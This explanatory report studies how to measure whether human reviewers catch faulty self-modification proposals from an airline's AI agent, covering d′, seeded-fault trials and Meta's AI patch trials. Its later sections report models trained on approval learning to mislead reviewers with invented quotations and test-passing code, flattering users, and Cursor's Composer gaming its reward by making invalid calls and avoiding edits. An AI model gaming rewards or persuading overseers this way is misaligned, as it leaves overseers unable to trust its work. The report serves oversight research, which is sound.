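Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The formula comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each proposal causes some level of suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Under these assumptions, d′ is the distance between the average suspicion for bad proposals and for good ones, in standard deviations. A reviewer who becomes stricter rejects more of both good and bad proposals, but d′ stays the same.

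Suppose the airline tests two formats, each with 80 sound proposals and 20 seeded faulty ones.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals rejected | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Sound proposals rejected | 4 of 80 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Approval rate | 88% | 78% |
| H − F | 35 points | 60 points |
| d′ | −0.253 + 1.645 = 1.39 | 0.524 + 1.282 = 1.81 |

Reviewers tell the two kinds of proposal apart better with format B, although format A looks smoother. They also have a lower threshold for rejecting proposals with format B. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for this threshold, −½[z(H) + z(F)], where a higher value means that the reviewer needs more evidence before rejecting. The value is 0.95 for format A and 0.38 for format B. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also distinguishes the threshold from the ability to tell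 cases apart when people get advice from AI, because similar performance can hide a shift in the threshold.

Two people can have nearly the same d′ but different values of H − F. In an example from *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance*, one person detects 10 of 14 signals and raises 4 false alarms in 14 trials without a signal, while another detects 13 and raises 9. Both have a d′ of about 1.1, but H − F is 43 percentage points for the first and 29 for the second.

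d′ also relies on an assumption, that suspicion varies equally for good and bad proposals. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* recommends an alternative that estimates the two spreads, but the estimate is unreliable with few trials. It's therefore best to report both rejection rates alongside any index. If a reviewer rejects all 20 faulty proposals, z(H) is infinite, and a common correction adds half a case to each count, which gives 20.5/21.

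Neither index accounts for how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, format B lets through six fewer faulty proposals and blocks four more sound ones, so it is better if approving a faulty proposal does more than two-thirds as much harm as rejecting a sound one. But in the airline's real queue, perhaps only 20 proposals in 1,000 are faulty. With the same rejection rates, format B would still let through six fewer faulty proposals but would block 49 more sound ones, so it would be better only if approving a faulty proposal did more than about eight times as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

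### How uncertain the comparison is

The usual standard error of d′, which *How to test for phasic modulation of neural and behavioural responses* takes from Gourevitch and Galanter, is

√(H(1 − H)/(n₁ × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F)/(n₀ × φ(z(F))²)),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of faulty and sound proposals and φ is the height of the normal curve. The 95% interval for d′ runs from 0.67 to 2.11 for format A and from 1.12 to 2.49 for format B. The difference between them is 0.41, with an interval of −0.58 to 1.41. So format B could be much better than format A, or somewhat worse.

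Even these intervals are rough, because the airline has only 20 faulty proposals per format. Jeff Miller of the University of Otago found that the standard interval is quite accurate with at least 50 to 100 trials of each kind.

If the rejection rates stayed the same, each format would need about 116 faulty and 464 sound proposals before the interval for the difference excluded zero. The airline would need about twice as many to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. At 20 minutes each, reviewing even 580 proposals would take over 190 hours per format. An airline that reviews ten proposals a month can't do this alone, but a company that sells an agent platform could pool results from many customers.

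### How to run a format trial

1. Collect proposals that informed people consider sound, and plant one fault in a copy of some of them. One copy might drop a supervisor's approval, while another might leave out the passengers who missed refund deadlines.
2. Note which part of the form could reveal each fault.
3. Decide in advance how many decisions to collect and how to compare the formats.
4. Have software assign the formats and the order at random. Each proposal should appear in both formats, but to different reviewers, and nobody should see both the sound and the faulty copy.
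5. Record the decision, the reason, the time and the reviewer's confidence.
6. Compare the rejection rates and d′ between formats.
7. Remove one field from the better format and repeat the trial, then put it back and remove another.

Both proposal formats being compared should contain the same faults, because some faults are much harder to find than others. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people caught between 8% and 75% of the hidden defects, depending on the task. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a trial in which two groups reviewed the same research paper with the same planted errors, and one group had an AI auditor's help. That design is sound, but each group had only four people.

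The order in which reviewers see proposals can also affect the results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. If each of the airline's format B proposals came right after an obvious failure, format B could look better than it is.

Reviewers need to give their reasons because a rejection can be right by accident. A reviewer might reject the flawed refund edit because they dislike its wording, without noticing the missing supervisor. Measuring reviewers' confidence shows whether a format makes them surer of their mistakes, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display did.

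Removing one field at a time is the most direct way to learn what each part of the form contributes, but it can mislead when fields overlap. If the missed deadlines appear under both "counterexamples" and "undo plan", removing either field may have no effect, and the airline might wrongly drop both. Testing six fields also makes a chance result more likely, as trying out many rules does, so the airline should repeat any test that gives a surprising result before changing the form.

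A trial of this kind still differs from ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Reviewers who know about the trial may read more carefully than usual, and faults are more common in the trial than in a real queue. The trial is therefore better for comparing formats than for estimating how many faults reviewers catch in ordinary work.

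### Deciding which proposals are bad

Seeded proposals should mostly contain faults that don't depend on anyone's values. For example, a proposal that promises to restore a text nobody has kept is faulty whatever the reviewer thinks of confirmation questions.

Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether saving 40 bookings is worth asking 1,960 extra questions. The airline could settle such trade-offs before the trial, for example by accepting up to 60 extra questions for each unwanted cancellation a rule prevents. A reviewer who follows that policy should prefer the fee-only rule to the rule for any cancellation. The fee-only rule adds 27 questions for each unwanted cancellation it prevents and the broader rule adds 49, so both are within that limit, but moving from the first to the second adds 1,285 questions to prevent 15 more, or 86 each. The trial would then measure how well reviewers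 apply the airline's policy, without testing whether the policy is right.

Where there is no policy, three people could examine the full evidence without a time limit and decide independently. The airline could calculate d′ from the proposals on which all three agree and report the others separately. This removes the hardest cases, so the trial is easier than real reviewing. For a disputed proposal, the airline can instead test whether reviewers understand it by asking them how many extra questions the rule would add and who would bear the risk.

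A verdict alone also may not show whether a reviewer missed a fault or noticed it and accepted it. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant noticed an error in an agent's work but thought it acceptable, and others changed their idea of a correct result as the work went on.

Mistakes in the labels can change the result considerably. Suppose four of the eight "sound" proposals that reviewers rejected under format B turn out to be bad. Reviewers then rejected 18 of 24 bad proposals and 4 of 76 sound ones, and d′ rises from 1.81 to about 2.29. Someone should therefore re-examine every "sound" proposal that reviewers rejected under either format, without knowing which format each one used.

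### Meta's trials with AI-written patches

Large companies can test review formats on real work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials at Meta. When a reviewer commented on a colleague's code, an AI model wrote a patch (a small code change) to address the comment. Neither control group had these patches.

| Change compared with no AI patches | Reviewers see the patch | Patch collapsed for reviewers |
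|---|---|---|
| Time the code spends in review | +5.5% | +0.4% |
| Time reviewers spend looking at it | +6.7% | +1.2% |
| Total time until the review closes | +3.0% | +0.3% |

Only the 5.5% and 6.7% increases were statistically significant. Reviewers had felt responsible for checking the AI's patches as well as their colleagues' code. In the second trial, Meta showed the patches in full to the code's authors and collapsed them for reviewers, who could still open them. Authors applied patches for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, about the same as the 10.7% before.

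The trials are good evidence that a small change in the display can alter how reviewers spend their time. They don't show which display led to better decisions, because Maddila and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers caught faulty patches. Some of the extra time in the first trial may have gone into useful checks.

The airline shouldn't conclude that it can collapse the diff. At Meta, the patch was a suggestion that the author could check before using, but the diff of a self-modification proposal is what the reviewer has to judge.

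### When agents train on approval

A company might want to use reviewers' decisions to train its agent. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that would get high ratings. Usually a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. If approval is the reward, an agent can get more of it by writing better proposals or by writing more convincing ones, and the reward is the same for both.

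In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge models' answers to questions about long stories and solutions to programming problems. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten to judge a program. They approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained with RLHF, but the work was hardly more often correct.

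| Share of wrong work that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Some answers about the stories included invented quotations or statistics. The programs became harder to read and often passed the few simple tests people wrote but failed the full set.

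Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models hadn't seen the stories at all. The model could therefore still learn to sound right, but it had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

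When they gave both models the full stories and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the harmful effect disappeared. It also disappeared when they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, although accuracy then stayed near chance. So missing text can't be the whole explanation. They repaired only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that their design is realistic, because people with limited time can't check long documents either.

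The original result is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading models. It may still be a fair warning for a company whose reviewers decide from a summary. If neither the agent nor the reviewer has the evidence to tell a good rule from a bad one, the reviewer can only reward persuasive writing.

Products have since shown related problems. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people.

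Cursor, which makes programming tools, trains its coding model Composer on how users respond to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two ways the model exploited this training. Cursor had left invalid tool calls out of the training data, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

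Neither trick required the model to deceive anyone. An airline agent trained on approvals could similarly learn to propose only spelling corrections, which would raise its approval rate while passengers kept losing bookings.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, without experimental evidence, that agents trained on flawed human judgements will make the kinds of mistake that later human review is unlikely to catch. For example, if reviewers always notice missing test results but never notice missing deadlines, training on their decisions removes only the first fault.

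An agent that keeps notes on which wording got past the reviewer, or a company that picks the prompt with the highest approval rate, applies the same pressure without changing the model's weights. The agent should still learn why a proposal was sent back, but the airline shouldn't reward it for approvals.

### Signals that are harder to game

Three other signals depend less on whether a proposal sounded convincing.

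| Signal | Why it is harder to game | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later reversals: how many approved rules the airline removes | The rule has to survive real use | Slow, and misses harm that nobody notices |
| Forecast scores: how often the agent's predictions come true | Outcomes decide the score | Covers only approved changes, and rewards easy predictions |
| Seeded faults: how many planted faults the reviewer catches | Somebody knows the right answer in advance | Planted faults may differ from real ones |

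Cursor already uses a form of the first signal. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often with the new version of Composer than with the version it was compared against. As with AllPath's removed rules, a reversal doesn't prove that a rule was bad. Reversals also don't reveal good proposals that the reviewer rejected. An agent trained on this signal might prefer rules too trivial for anyone to remove.

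Forecast scores mainly measure the agent, since even a reviewer who approves everything could work with an agent that forecasts well.

Only seeded faults test the reviewer directly, but the airline also needs to include sound proposals. Anthropic's study with planted commands counted how often testers refused dangerous commands, and a tester who refused everything would have scored perfectly on that measure.

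Planted faults can also give false reassurance. Wen and colleagues tried a method that detects wrong programs from a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than chance on their own model. Reviewers may likewise become good at spotting the faults that test designers think of but still miss others. The airline should therefore base new seeded proposals on real mistakes that reviewers missed, and keep these proposals where the agent can't read them.

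A small airline could put one seeded proposal a month into the ordinary queue. Reviewers should know about the practice but not the timing, and software must stop a seeded proposal from taking effect if they approve it. Twelve proposals a year are too few to compare formats, but they can reveal a serious problem. If reviewers missed all 12, their true catch rate would probably be below 22%.
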